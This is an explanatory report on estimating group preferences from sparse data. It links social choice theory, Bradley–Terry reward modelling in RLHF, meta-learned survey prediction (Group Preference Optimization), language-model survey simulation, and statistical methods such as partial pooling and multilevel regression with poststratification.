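# Few-shot inference of group preferences and its relation to social choice theory

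## What is a group preference function, and what does "few-shot" mean here?

A group preference function assigns each option a number for how strongly a group favours it, or each pair of options a number for how strongly the group favours one over the other. The group might be the adults of a country, the participants in an online consultation, or the people an AI company pays to compare a chatbot's answers. Nobody can ask every member about every option, so the numbers come from a sample of answers and a method for estimating the rest. "Few-shot" is a machine-learning term for learning a new task from a handful of examples. Few-shot inference of group preferences means making these estimates from a very small sample.

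Social choice theory is the study of how to turn the preferences of a group's members into a collective decision. It dates to the eighteenth century, when two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, disagreed about how to count votes. It is relevant to machine learning because any score given to a whole group's preference for an option combines the preferences of its members, and the method of combining them can determine which option ranks first.

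### Profiles and voting rules

The usual starting point is a preference profile, which lists every member's ranking of the options. A social choice function turns a profile into a collective choice. Under plurality, the most familiar such function, everyone votes for a single option and the option with the most votes wins.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With n options, a person's favourite gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last, and the option with the highest total wins. An option's total also equals the number of people who prefer it to each rival, summed over all rivals, so a Borda score measures how often people prefer an option to the others. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority comparison, and some profiles have none.

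In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 45 rank three options A > B > C, 35 rank them C > B > A, and 20 rank them B > C > A.

| Option | First choices | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | – | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 55 | – | 65 | 120 |
| C | 35 | 55 | 35 | – | 90 |

Plurality picks A, but A loses head-to-head to both B and C. B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 65 to 35, so B is the Condorcet winner, and it also has the highest Borda score. These numbers are not unusual. Borda noticed in 1784 that plurality can elect an option that loses every head-to-head contest (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Voting Methods*). The encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory* entry gives a version in which the voters split 34, 33 and 33 per cent.

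Now suppose a survey asks the 100 people for their favourite. The shares of the group choosing each answer are its response distribution, here 45 per cent for A, 20 for B and 35 for C. Even a method that predicts these shares perfectly without running the survey doesn't settle what the group should choose, because a group with very different rankings can produce the same shares. Suppose the 35 people who chose C instead rank the options C > A > B, and the 20 who chose B rank them B > A > C. First choices are unchanged, but A now beats B by 80 to 20 and C by 65 to 35. The response distribution therefore can't show whether A would beat both alternatives in head-to-head votes or lose to both.

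Full rankings would remove that ambiguity, but people would still disagree about how to count them. *Voting Methods* works through a case with 21 voters and four candidates in which C beats each rival head to head. B loses to C by only 11 to 10 but beats the fourth candidate 21 to 0, which helps B finish with 44 Borda points to C's 38. Condorcet's method would therefore elect C and Borda's would elect B, and both choices have serious defenders today. Arrow's theorem gives some reason to doubt that a better rule will end the dispute, because it shows that no method of ranking three or more options meets five plausible-looking conditions at once.

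### Four things called a group's preference

The response distribution is the version closest to ordinary polling. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), which presents a method for predicting a group's survey answers, uses it to represent a group's preference on each question as a list of shares, one per answer option, that add up to 1. The list preserves disagreement, since a 50–50 split looks different from a 90–10 split. It omits everything below each person's first choice and how strongly anyone feels.

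Recording the shares for each question separately also loses information about how many people hold a given combination of views. If 60 per cent of a group want lower taxes and 60 per cent want higher public spending, the share who want both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

A table of pairwise win rates is a different object, which gives, for every pair of options, the share of a population that prefers one to the other. The middle columns of the table above are an example. Some papers reserve the name "preference function" for this table, but this report uses it more broadly. The win rates are enough to find a Condorcet winner if there is one, and adding up an option's row gives its Borda score.

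Win rates don't determine how many people rank each option first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show this with two small populations. In the first, a third of the people rank X > Y > Z, a third rank Y > X > Z, and a third rank Z > X > Y. In the second, two thirds rank X > Y > Z and the rest rank Z > Y > X. Both populations prefer X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z by two to one, so their win rates are identical. But Y is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. Anyone who wants to give each camp influence in proportion to its size needs to know which population is the real one, and that can't be determined from the win rates. Shares of first choices don't determine the win rates either, so neither can be derived from the other.

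Win rates also don't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. In an example with invented numbers, 80 of every 100 users each gain one point of benefit when the chatbot drops the topic, and the other 20 each lose ten. Dropping it has a win rate of 80 per cent but lowers the average benefit by 1.2 points.

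Average utility reflects that harm. A utility is a number for how much a person values an option, and an option's average utility is the mean of those numbers over the group. In the example with 100 people, suppose everybody's utility is 1 for their favourite, 0 for their last choice and m, a value in between, for their middle choice. A then averages 0.45 and B averages 0.20 + 0.80m. If people value their second choice nearly as much as their first, B's average is much higher. If m is below about 0.31, A has the higher average, although majorities still prefer B to A and C to A.

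Averaging has two problems of its own. It hides the spread, because an option that gives everybody 0.5 has the same average as one that gives half the group 1 and the other half 0. It also requires a common scale. If m is 0.5, B leads A by 0.60 to 0.45. Multiplying all the numbers of A's forty-five supporters by ten changes neither their rankings nor the ratio between their first and second choices, yet A then leads by 4.5 to about 2.6.

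Economists have long disagreed about whether there is a right way to scale one person's utilities against another's. Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people had no meaning. Amartya Sen replied that a planner judging social welfare may be entitled to use more information than rankings provide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking options by the sum of utilities makes sense only if a gain of one unit means the same for everyone. Ballots and comparisons between options don't establish this, so whoever builds the model has to assume it.

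Most of the methods in this field don't ask for utilities. They ask people to compare two options and then work backwards, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring a to b is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities:

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}$$

Two options with equal utilities are equally likely to be preferred. A utility gap of 1 gives the higher-utility option about a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make people's actual comparisons most probable.

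The formula naturally describes one person who has a fixed scale of values and sometimes makes mistakes, more often when the options are close in value. Applied to a group, it assigns everyone a single scale and treats disagreement as error. It gives the same result for a hundred people who each choose the first of two options 55% of the time as for a group in which 55 people always choose the first and 45 always choose the second.

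Sometimes the single scale cannot reproduce the win rates. In the example with 100 people, B's 65–35 win over C implies a utility gap of about 0.62, and C's 55–45 win over A implies a gap of about 0.20. Together these gaps put B 0.82 above A, which implies that B beats A with 69 per cent, but the actual figure is 55 per cent. A fitted model has to compromise between the three results, and its scores are neither the win rates nor, in general, the group's average utilities.

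This matters outside theory because of how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and the developer fits a reward model to those comparisons, typically using the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is a function that takes an output and returns a number for how much people are likely to prefer it. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score well.

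The richest of the four objects is a distribution over individual utilities. It describes how many people hold each possible scale, rather than giving one scale for the group. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gives a compact version in which each person is a list of weights and each option is a list of features. A person's utility for an option is the weighted sum of its features, and the group is a probability distribution over lists of weights.

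From that distribution one can calculate the average and spread of any option's utility, as well as win rates and first choices. One can also use criteria that combine several of these, such as average utility minus a penalty for how unequally people fare. But the problem of comparing people remains. Ge and colleagues fix every person's list of weights at the same overall length, which is a decision not to let stronger preferences count for more.

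An intermediate approach, used by Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates a separate distribution of utilities for each option. This identifies divisive options, but not whether two of them please the same half of the group or opposite halves. That difference matters when the group can choose two options rather than one.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Capturing more of this detail requires more data, and data can be scarce in largely unrelated ways.

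"Few-shot" can mean that a group has answered only a few questions. A polling organisation has interviewed many of the group's members, so the shares for each question asked are reliable, but the group's answers to other questions are unknown. Papers with "few-shot" in the title often mean only this. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, give their model about 15 or 20 known answers from a new group, and each of these "shots" summarises many people's responses.

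The sample may also be small because only a couple of dozen people from the group have answered the questions, even if the questions are the right ones. If a large population prefers B to A by 55 to 45, a majority of a random sample of 25 people will prefer A about three times in ten. A method that treats those 25 people's answers as the group's known answers will carry the error into every prediction it makes from them. If a method predicts answers to new questions well from reliable shares, that is no evidence that it can do so from shares this rough.

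The third shortage is of answers per member. Online consultations invite people to submit proposals and vote on other people's, and there are soon too many for anyone to read. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) collected four such consultations with almost 90,000 participants and a million votes, or about eleven votes per person. Software has to predict the rest, and predictions that are mostly right can still misrepresent the group's preferences. In an illustration from the paper, a model predicts 75 per cent of the withheld votes correctly, yet its predictions lower the approval of a widely supported proposal from 80 per cent to 40.

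A system can infer a person's preferences from a few answers if it has already learned from other people's data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that first learns a fixed set of basic reward functions from earlier annotators and then represents a new annotator as a weighted mixture of them. Because only the weights have to be estimated, a very small number of comparisons is enough, provided the new annotator's preferences resemble some mixture of the earlier annotators' preferences. The system will also assign weights to a person with a quite different outlook, but they will represent that person's preferences poorly.

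RLHF data can be sparser still. Developers often discard the identity of the person behind each comparison, which, as Ge and colleagues point out, leaves as little as one bit of information per person, namely which of two answers they preferred. Adding more people doesn't fix this the way it fixes a small poll. If a million members of the two populations that Kim and colleagues constructed each made one anonymous comparison, the measured win rates would be almost exact. But they would also be almost identical for the two populations, even though Y is the favourite of a third of one population and of no one in the other.

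## How can a group's answers to new questions be predicted from its answers to a few?

A polling organisation that has put 20 questions to a group may want to know how the group would answer hundreds of others. The 20 results alone are little help, but if other groups have answered all the questions, a model can learn from them which answers tend to go together. Machine-learning researchers use the term meta-learning for training a model on many groups so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), by Zhao and colleagues, is an early and fairly simple example.

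### How Group Preference Optimization works

GPO first uses a language model to convert a question and one of its answer options into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then pairs each embedding with a score, which is the share of the group that chose that option. A question with four options gives four such pairs, and their scores add up to 1. The embeddings are the same for every group because they represent only the question and the option.

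GPO feeds the pairs into a small six-layer transformer, separate from the language model that made the embeddings. A transformer is the same general type of neural network as a language model, and it can use information from other input items when processing each one.

At each training step, the program picks a group at random and splits its data into context points and target points. The transformer receives the scores of the context points and has to predict those of the target points. All the options of a question go into the same part, since three of its four shares would otherwise give away the fourth. Training adjusts the transformer's parameters θ to make this quantity as large as possible:

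$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\left(y_i^{g}\mid x_{1:m},\,y_{1:m}^{g},\,x_i\right)\right]$$

Here g is the group, n is its number of data points, and the first m points are the context. Each x is an embedding and each y is a score. The sum adds the log-probabilities the model gives to the targets' true scores, and the expectation averages over groups and context sizes. Because m varies from step to step, the model learns to work with both small and large contexts.

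After training, the model predicts a new group's answers without updating its parameters. The user supplies the group's known answers as context and the questions of interest as targets.

An ordinary transformer receives positional encodings, which mark each item's position in a sequence. GPO leaves these out because the order of survey results is irrelevant, so shuffling the context doesn't change the predictions. Without positions, the network might be unable to match scores to options, so GPO enters each embedding and its score as a single item. For targets, a 0 takes the place of the score.

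A mask then lets context points draw on each other but lets a target draw only on the context. The targets are therefore conditionally independent given the context, so the prediction for one question doesn't depend on which other questions the user includes. Zhao and colleagues tried versions that let predictions depend on one another and saw no noticeable improvement. A conventional transformer, with positional encodings and with each prediction fed into the next, scored 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for GPO.

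The mask separates even the options of a single question, so their raw scores need not add up to 1. A final softmax converts these scores into a response distribution for each question. It raises e to the power of each option's score, then divides each result by the sum of the results for that question. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

### The alignment score

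Zhao and colleagues measure success with an alignment score, which is 1 when predicted and real distributions match exactly. They use two versions of it. When the answers have a natural order, as from "a great deal" to "not at all", the score relies on the Wasserstein distance W. This is the smallest amount of movement along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other. With N answer options and a set Q of questions, the score is

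$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[1-\frac{W(P_1(q),P_2(q))}{N-1}\right]$$

where P₁ and P₂ are the two distributions and N − 1 is the largest distance possible.

Suppose a group divides 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent over four ordered options, and a model with no information about the group predicts 25 per cent for each. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 steps, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. An uninformed prediction can thus get a high score. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) found the same on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions. Predicting equal shares for every option gave an average normalised distance of 0.178, or a score of 0.82. Samples redrawn from the survey's own respondents differed from the original results by an average of 0.031, or a score of 0.97. Most of the useful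 range therefore lies between 0.82 and 0.97, and a gain of a few hundredths is a sizeable part of it.

For questions whose options have no order, the score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the shares option by option. These scores aren't comparable with those for questions whose options are ordered.

### How well it worked

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on two datasets, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. OpinionQA takes its questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The researchers used 500 of these questions, on which groups often disagree, and 22 groups defined by region, education, gender, ideology, income, party, race or religion. GlobalOpinionQA draws on Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They used 2,554 of its questions and 14 countries, including Nigeria and New Zealand.

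Group Preference Optimization (GPO) was trained on 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the groups and tested on the others. Each test group supplied 15 context examples when the embeddings came from the language model Alpaca-7B, and 20 when they came from Llama2-13B-chat. On average, GPO scored 7.1 per cent higher than the next-best method on OpinionQA and 8.4 per cent higher on GlobalOpinionQA.

On OpinionQA, the method that came closest to GPO was a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on the same training groups, with the context examples in its prompt. On the country data, it took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. Training a separate reward model for each group did worse, perhaps because 15 or 20 examples are too few. Putting a group's known answers into the prompt of an unmodified language model led to worse predictions than giving it no information about the group.

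On OpinionQA, GPO's score rose from 0.920 to 0.946 when the share of groups used for training increased from 40 to 80 per cent. Adding a description of the group to the input lowered the score at 80 per cent to 0.926. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the small transformer lacks the general knowledge to use a label such as "Hindu", and that the group's answers are more informative.

Another test treated each person as a group of one. It used 100 participants from each of 15 surveys and 30 answers per person, 12 as context and 18 as targets. Across the 15 topics, GPO predicted people's actual answers more often than the other methods did. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes an adaptation of GPO to individual reward models, in which the transformer predicts which of two chatbot answers a person prefers.

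Among the later work discussed here, only *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares its method directly with GPO on group survey data. It uses Pew's international surveys, with 60 per cent of the groups for training and the rest for testing. Each group trains its own copy of the transformer and a server averages the copies, so no group has to share its data. This method scored about 4 per cent higher than ordinary GPO on unseen groups and converged in roughly half as many rounds. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses predictors of this kind to supply rewards when several groups train a chatbot together.

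GPO's lead over Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat doesn't show that it would beat a current model, because those were 2023 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and are now outdated. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) gave GPT-5 an average alignment score of 0.862 with the World Values Survey, higher than the older models it tested, although every model did much better for some countries than for others. These scores can't be compared with Zhao and colleagues' results because they cover different questions and countries.

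The poor result from putting examples in the prompt may also be out of date. In *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), eight language models predicted how demographic groups divide between positive, neutral and negative attitudes. Examples in the prompt brought all eight models' predictions closer to the real division, but general-purpose models still reproduced survey results unreliably, especially for under-represented groups.

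### It saves questions, not people

GPO can save a pollster from asking hundreds of further questions, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who have to answer the first 15 or 20, because each score in the context summarises many people's answers.

It also isn't given the number of people behind each score, so it can't adjust for a small sample. Survey researchers handle small samples with methods such as partial pooling, which combines a group's own data with data from similar groups. More recently, they have also used synthetic respondents, which are language models that answer as a described person.

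### Why a few answers can be enough

Opinions are correlated, and a simple formula shows how that helps. Suppose the share of group g that gives a certain answer to question q is roughly

$$y_{gq}\approx \mu_q+a_g b_q$$

where μ_q is the average share across groups, a_g is the group's position on some underlying dimension, such as left to right, and b_q is how strongly the answer depends on that position. The training groups provide estimates of μ_q and b_q for every question. The new group's few answers provide an estimate of a_g, and the formula fills in the rest.

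In a made-up example, support for taxing the wealthy rises across the training groups by 8 percentage points for every 10 points of support for stricter gun laws. A new group that is 20 points above average on guns should then be about 16 points above average on taxes. Real groups differ along several dimensions, so the formula needs more terms and more context examples, though still far fewer examples than there are questions. GPO's transformer can learn something similar from the training groups without having the formula built in.

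The prediction goes wrong when a new group combines opinions in a way that the training groups didn't. If a religious minority favours strict gun laws but opposes higher taxes, for example, its answers about guns will push the prediction about taxes in the wrong direction, and more answers about guns won't correct it. Predictions should also be poor when the context has little to do with the target question. Twenty answers about technology may not help predict a group's position on abortion, and the best available guess is then the average, μ_q.

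That average was always available in Zhao and colleagues' tests. They held out groups but not questions, so the transformer had already trained on other groups' answers to every test question. The American groups also overlap, so when Republicans are the test group, many of them have already contributed to the training data as conservatives, men or Protestants.

Zhao and colleagues didn't compare GPO with the obvious benchmark, which is to predict that a new group answers each question as the training groups did on average. Some of GPO's lead probably comes from learning how Americans in general answer a question, which most of the competing methods had no chance to do. In a few published examples, its predictions do move in the right direction for particular groups, but the average scores don't separate the effect of adapting to a group from the effect of learning how Americans answer in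 general.

Answers can also be correlated because the questions are worded similarly. Two questions with nearly the same meaning get nearly the same answers, and their embeddings are close together. Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues proposed in 2014 that much of the pattern in survey answers comes from this similarity. They explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire using only the similarity of the questions.

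Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested whether language models do better than that. They hid some of each person's answers in two surveys of about 20 questions, one on automated vehicles and one on light electric vehicles. Three recent models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna, then predicted the hidden answers. The competing method chose the answer whose embedding was closest to an answer the person had given.

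The language models did best at every setting in the survey on automated vehicles. In the other survey, they did no better than the simple method when they had only a fifth of the answers, or about four per person. The first survey's data are public and the second's are not, so the models may have done better on the first partly because its data were in their training. Although this experiment concerned individuals, whose answers are noisier than a group's average, it gives a reason to distrust a good result on a public survey whose questions resemble one another.

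### Questions that no group has answered

Suh and colleagues took on the harder problem of predicting answers to questions that were absent from the training data altogether. They fine-tuned language models on 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups. The input is a question and a description of a group, such as people living in the southern United States. The output is a probability for each answer option. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares p_H and the predicted shares p_θ:

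$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_{a}p_H(a)\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

This is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. The method needs a description of the group but none of its answers to the new survey.

Fine-tuning four language models reduced their average distance from the real OpinionQA results by 32 to 46 per cent compared with the best alternative for each model. None of the test surveys were in the training data. The improvement was similar, at 39 to 42 per cent, on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

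Suh and colleagues mention GPO but didn't run it. Zhao and colleagues' scores convert to the same distance, though, which allows a rough comparison:

| Prediction on OpinionQA | Information available | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all options | None | 0.178 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompt only (Suh and colleagues) | Description of the group | 0.138 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned (Suh and colleagues) | Description of the group; answers to other surveys | 0.094 |
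| GPO with Alpaca-7B (Zhao and colleagues) | 15 examples from the group; other groups' answers to the same questions | 0.054–0.080 |
| New sample of the survey's respondents | The real answers | 0.031 |

The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But GPO came closer to the real answers with a language model a tenth of the size, most likely because it used other groups' answers to the same question, as the middle column shows.

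Suh and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had taught the models about differences between groups or only how Americans answer surveys in general. They gave the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model the description of one group and compared its predictions with another group's answers. For groups with different levels of education, the mismatch grew with the educational gap, as does the difference between the real groups' answers. The model without fine-tuning showed no such pattern, so fine-tuning had taught the model something about these differences.

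The fine-tuned model also worked for groups that weren't in its training data. For age groups, it closed 45 per cent of the gap between prompting alone and the best achievable result, compared with 47 per cent for the groups it had trained on. Age groups are only a mild test of how well the model handles unfamiliar groups, because people over 65, for example, also belong to the parties, regions and religions in the training data.

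More data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of the questions and answers gave 72 to 78 per cent of the improvement that came from training on all of them. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance to about 0.07 for one of their models.

### Learning the differences between groups

Huang, Li and Shao (2025) object in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* that fine-tuning of this kind may do little more than reproduce its training data. They drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from five large surveys and tried to recover the full surveys' results for small subgroups. Using the sample's own shares as the estimate gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, reduced it only to 0.119. The paper doesn't divide these distances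 by the length of the scale, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

An alternative, Distribution Shift Alignment, relies on the idea that a language model may well predict correctly that young people like sports cars more than middle-aged people do, even if it can't predict how many people like them. The method first fine-tunes the model on the sample in the ordinary way. It then takes pairs of subgroups that differ in a single characteristic, such as rural and urban people of the same age, sex and politics, and compares their answers at matching points of the two distributions, for instance the score below which the lowest tenth of each subgroup falls.

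The method combines all the pairs that differ in the same way to estimate a typical shift from rural to urban. It applies this shift to the prediction for the larger subgroup and trains the model to move its prediction for the smaller subgroup towards the result. Predictions for a subgroup with a dozen respondents can thus benefit from data on thousands of other respondents.

This brought the distance down to 0.103. Across the tests, the method needed 53 to 69 per cent less survey data than the raw sample for similar accuracy, so unlike GPO it reduces the number of people who need to be surveyed. It assumes that moving from the country to the city has the same effect whatever a person's other characteristics. If city life makes young people more liberal and leaves older people unchanged, the typical shift is wrong for both groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real characteristics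 are correlated, but report that the method worked well anyway.

They also tested the method on the World Values Survey, without any data from the target questions or populations. The training data came from 46 countries, and the new populations were eight African countries. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method reduced the distance by 18 to 21 per cent for new questions in the training countries, by 7 to 12 per cent for familiar questions in the new countries, and by 5 to 9 per cent when both were new. The gains may be smaller in new countries because the difference between, say, rural and urban opinion isn't the same in Ethiopia as in the training countries.

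*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) applies a similar idea to published national surveys. Its fine-tuned language model starts from the national result for a question and predicts how far a group's answers differ from it. If the model has learned nothing useful about the group, the prediction stays at the national result, which is the benchmark that GPO's tests lacked. The method only works for questions that people have already answered in a national survey.

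### Weighting simulated people

Fine-tuning takes a lot of data and computing power. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) instead prompts an unmodified language model to play up to 300 characters with different values, ideologies and habits of thought. Each character answers the survey. As the set grows, the program favours the types of character that make the answers more varied.

The characters don't have to resemble real members of the population. A regression gives each one a weight, so that their weighted answers match the population's known answers as closely as possible:

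$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{k}\Big(r_{ik}-\sum_{j}w_j d_{j,ik}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_j |w_j|$$

Here r_ik is the real share choosing option k of question i, and d_j,ik is 1 if character j chose that option and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero, leaving an average of about 106 characters with nonzero weights. Another penalty, which the formula omits, keeps the sum of each question's predicted shares close to 1. The same weights then produce predictions for the remaining questions.

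Across 14 surveys from the American Trends Panel, the mean squared error was 0.014, so predicted shares were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Characters from a simpler prompt gave an error of 0.025, or about 16 points. On one survey, replacing the weights with a plain average raised the error from 0.009 to 0.033.

The method is cheap, at about 80 cents per survey, but Wang and colleagues tested it with far more examples than the 15 or 20 used for GPO. They chose and fitted the weights using 85 per cent of each survey's questions, or about 57 to 118 questions.

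Their experiments with the World Values Survey give evidence of both expected weaknesses. When the known and unknown questions covered the same mix of topics, the error was about 0.015 for the United States, 0.014 for Britain and 0.024 for Hong Kong. When the known questions dealt with general attitudes, religion and ethics and the unknown ones with politics, the errors rose to 0.022, 0.025 and 0.028. The two cases used different test questions, so the change of topic may not account for the whole increase.

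Wang and colleagues took the characters they had created for the United States and fitted new weights to Hong Kong's answers. On average, these characters predicted Hong Kong's answers better than characters created for Hong Kong did, apparently because the American set was more varied. But their errors were larger on questions where American and Hong Kong opinion differed more, and on the questions where the two differed most, the Hong Kong characters more often did better.

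Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned model on 22 American subgroups. The fine-tuned model's average distance was 0.107, and the standard version of *Prompts to Proxies* had distances of 0.121 to 0.123. The best of several variants matched the fine-tuned model, but it had the advantage of weights based on the subgroups' answers to other questions in the same survey, while the fine-tuned model had no answers from that survey. On World Values Survey questions, which Suh and colleagues hadn't trained their model for, the weighted characters had errors of 0.009 to 0.013, compared with 0.025 for the fine-tuned model.

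Most of the accuracy on those questions came from knowing the country, and fitting separate weights for each subgroup added little. In the best variant, the error was 0.0088 with subgroup weights and 0.0092 with the weights of the whole American population applied to every subgroup.

In another experiment, answers to the same questions from a different survey wave were more useful than answers to other questions from the same wave. Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct American answers to an earlier wave of the World Values Survey from the answers to other questions in that wave. One version was typically off by about 11 percentage points with 5 known answers and about 10 with 72, with another 19 questions reserved for tuning. Reusing the American answers to the same questions from the later wave gave an error of about 6 points. Using the simulated characters only to predict the change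 between the two waves reduced the error slightly further.

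## How can a group's opinion be estimated from a few of its members?

GPO starts from shares that a pollster has measured on a large sample. If only ten people from a group have answered, the shares are uncertain, and asking the same ten people more questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Survey statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, and newer methods are worth using only if they outperform theirs.

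### Direct estimation

The simplest method, direct estimation, takes the sample's share as the group's share. If 7 of 10 randomly chosen members say yes to a proposal, the estimate is 0.70. To see how far off it may be, count each yes as 1 and each no as 0. A single answer then has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the true share, and averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

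$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the standard error is about 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points, and the actual error will exceed this about three times in ten. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. The size of the population barely matters, so ten people are about as informative about a country as about a town.

Direct estimation works well for a whole country but badly for its regions. A random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Dividing that sample among 50 regions leaves about 20 respondents in each and raises the standard error to about 11 points.

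### Partial pooling

Suppose the average share saying yes across many similar groups is 0.5. That average is the best guess for a group with no respondents, but it hardly matters for a group with thousands. For groups in between, partial pooling combines the average with the group's own responses.

One way to derive it is to assume that the groups' true shares follow a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ. The higher κ is, the less the groups differ. Before anyone in a group has answered, its share has the distribution Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ). Each yes adds 1 to the first parameter and each no adds 1 to the second. After y yeses among n answers, the expected share is

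$$\hat p=\frac{y+\mu\kappa}{n+\kappa}$$

κ acts as a number of extra answers, split the way the average group splits. With μ = 0.5 and κ = 20, the formula adds 10 yeses and 10 noes to the real answers, so the estimate is (7 + 10)/30, or 0.57. The group's own result gets a third of the weight and the average gets two thirds. The estimate would be 0.67 if 70 of 100 people had said yes, and 0.70 if 700 of 1,000 had.

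A κ of 20 means that the groups' true shares have a standard deviation of about 11 points. In practice, the software estimates κ from how much more the groups' results vary than they would from sampling error alone. If the standard deviation were 20 points, κ would be about 5 and the estimate for the group of ten would be 0.63.

If the assumptions hold, the remaining uncertainty about this group is about 9 points, compared with 14.5 for direct estimation. Pooling improves estimates on average, but makes them worse for unusual groups. If 90 per cent of a group's members would say yes, pooled estimates from samples of ten will average only 63 per cent. Partial pooling therefore works worst for small groups with distinctive views, even though a survey may have been commissioned to find out what those groups think.

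### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Pooling information across groups works better when the groups are similar. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) uses people's characteristics to determine whose responses inform each estimate. It is the dominant method for estimating opinion in areas such as American states and British constituencies, according to *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026).

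The first step divides the population into cells, such as women aged 25 to 34 with a degree, and fits a regression to the survey. A simple version with only sex and age is

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_c)=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{sex}_c+u_{\mathrm{age}(c)},\qquad u\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where p_c is the share of cell c saying yes and the logit is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Each age band has its own effect u, and the model pools these effects. If the data suggest that age makes little difference, σ is small and the age bands' estimates move closer together. Even a cell without respondents gets a prediction, based on people of the same sex and people of the same age.

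The second step, poststratification, weights the cells by their real share of the population:

$$\theta_g=\sum_{c}\pi_c\,y_c$$

Here θ_g is the estimate for area g, y_c is the model's prediction for cell c, and π_c is that cell's share of the area's population according to the census. Suppose graduates make up 60 per cent of a sample but 30 per cent of a town. If 60 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of other residents support a proposal, the sample shows 52 per cent support, but poststratification gives 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40, or 46 per cent.

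MRP needs predictors strongly related to the answer, as *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) points out, and a count of the people in every cell. A census often can't supply both. Marbach notes that privacy rules usually restrict tables for small areas to a handful of variables, and that few censuses record party identification, one of the best predictors of political opinion.

Analysts fill the gap with assumptions, for instance that education is unrelated to age within an area. Marbach instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates that the published tables allow. In data on Swiss referendums, this range was narrow enough to distinguish areas with high support from those with low support. The range reflects only uncertainty about the size of the cells, so the predictions for the people in them may still be wrong.

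### Samples that weighting can't repair

Weighting graduates correctly helps only if the graduates who took part resemble those who didn't. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) states the assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, answers are distributed the same way in the survey as in the population. If supporters of a proposal are less willing to take part than opponents of the same age, sex and education, MRP will underestimate support, and interviewing more people in the same way won't correct this.

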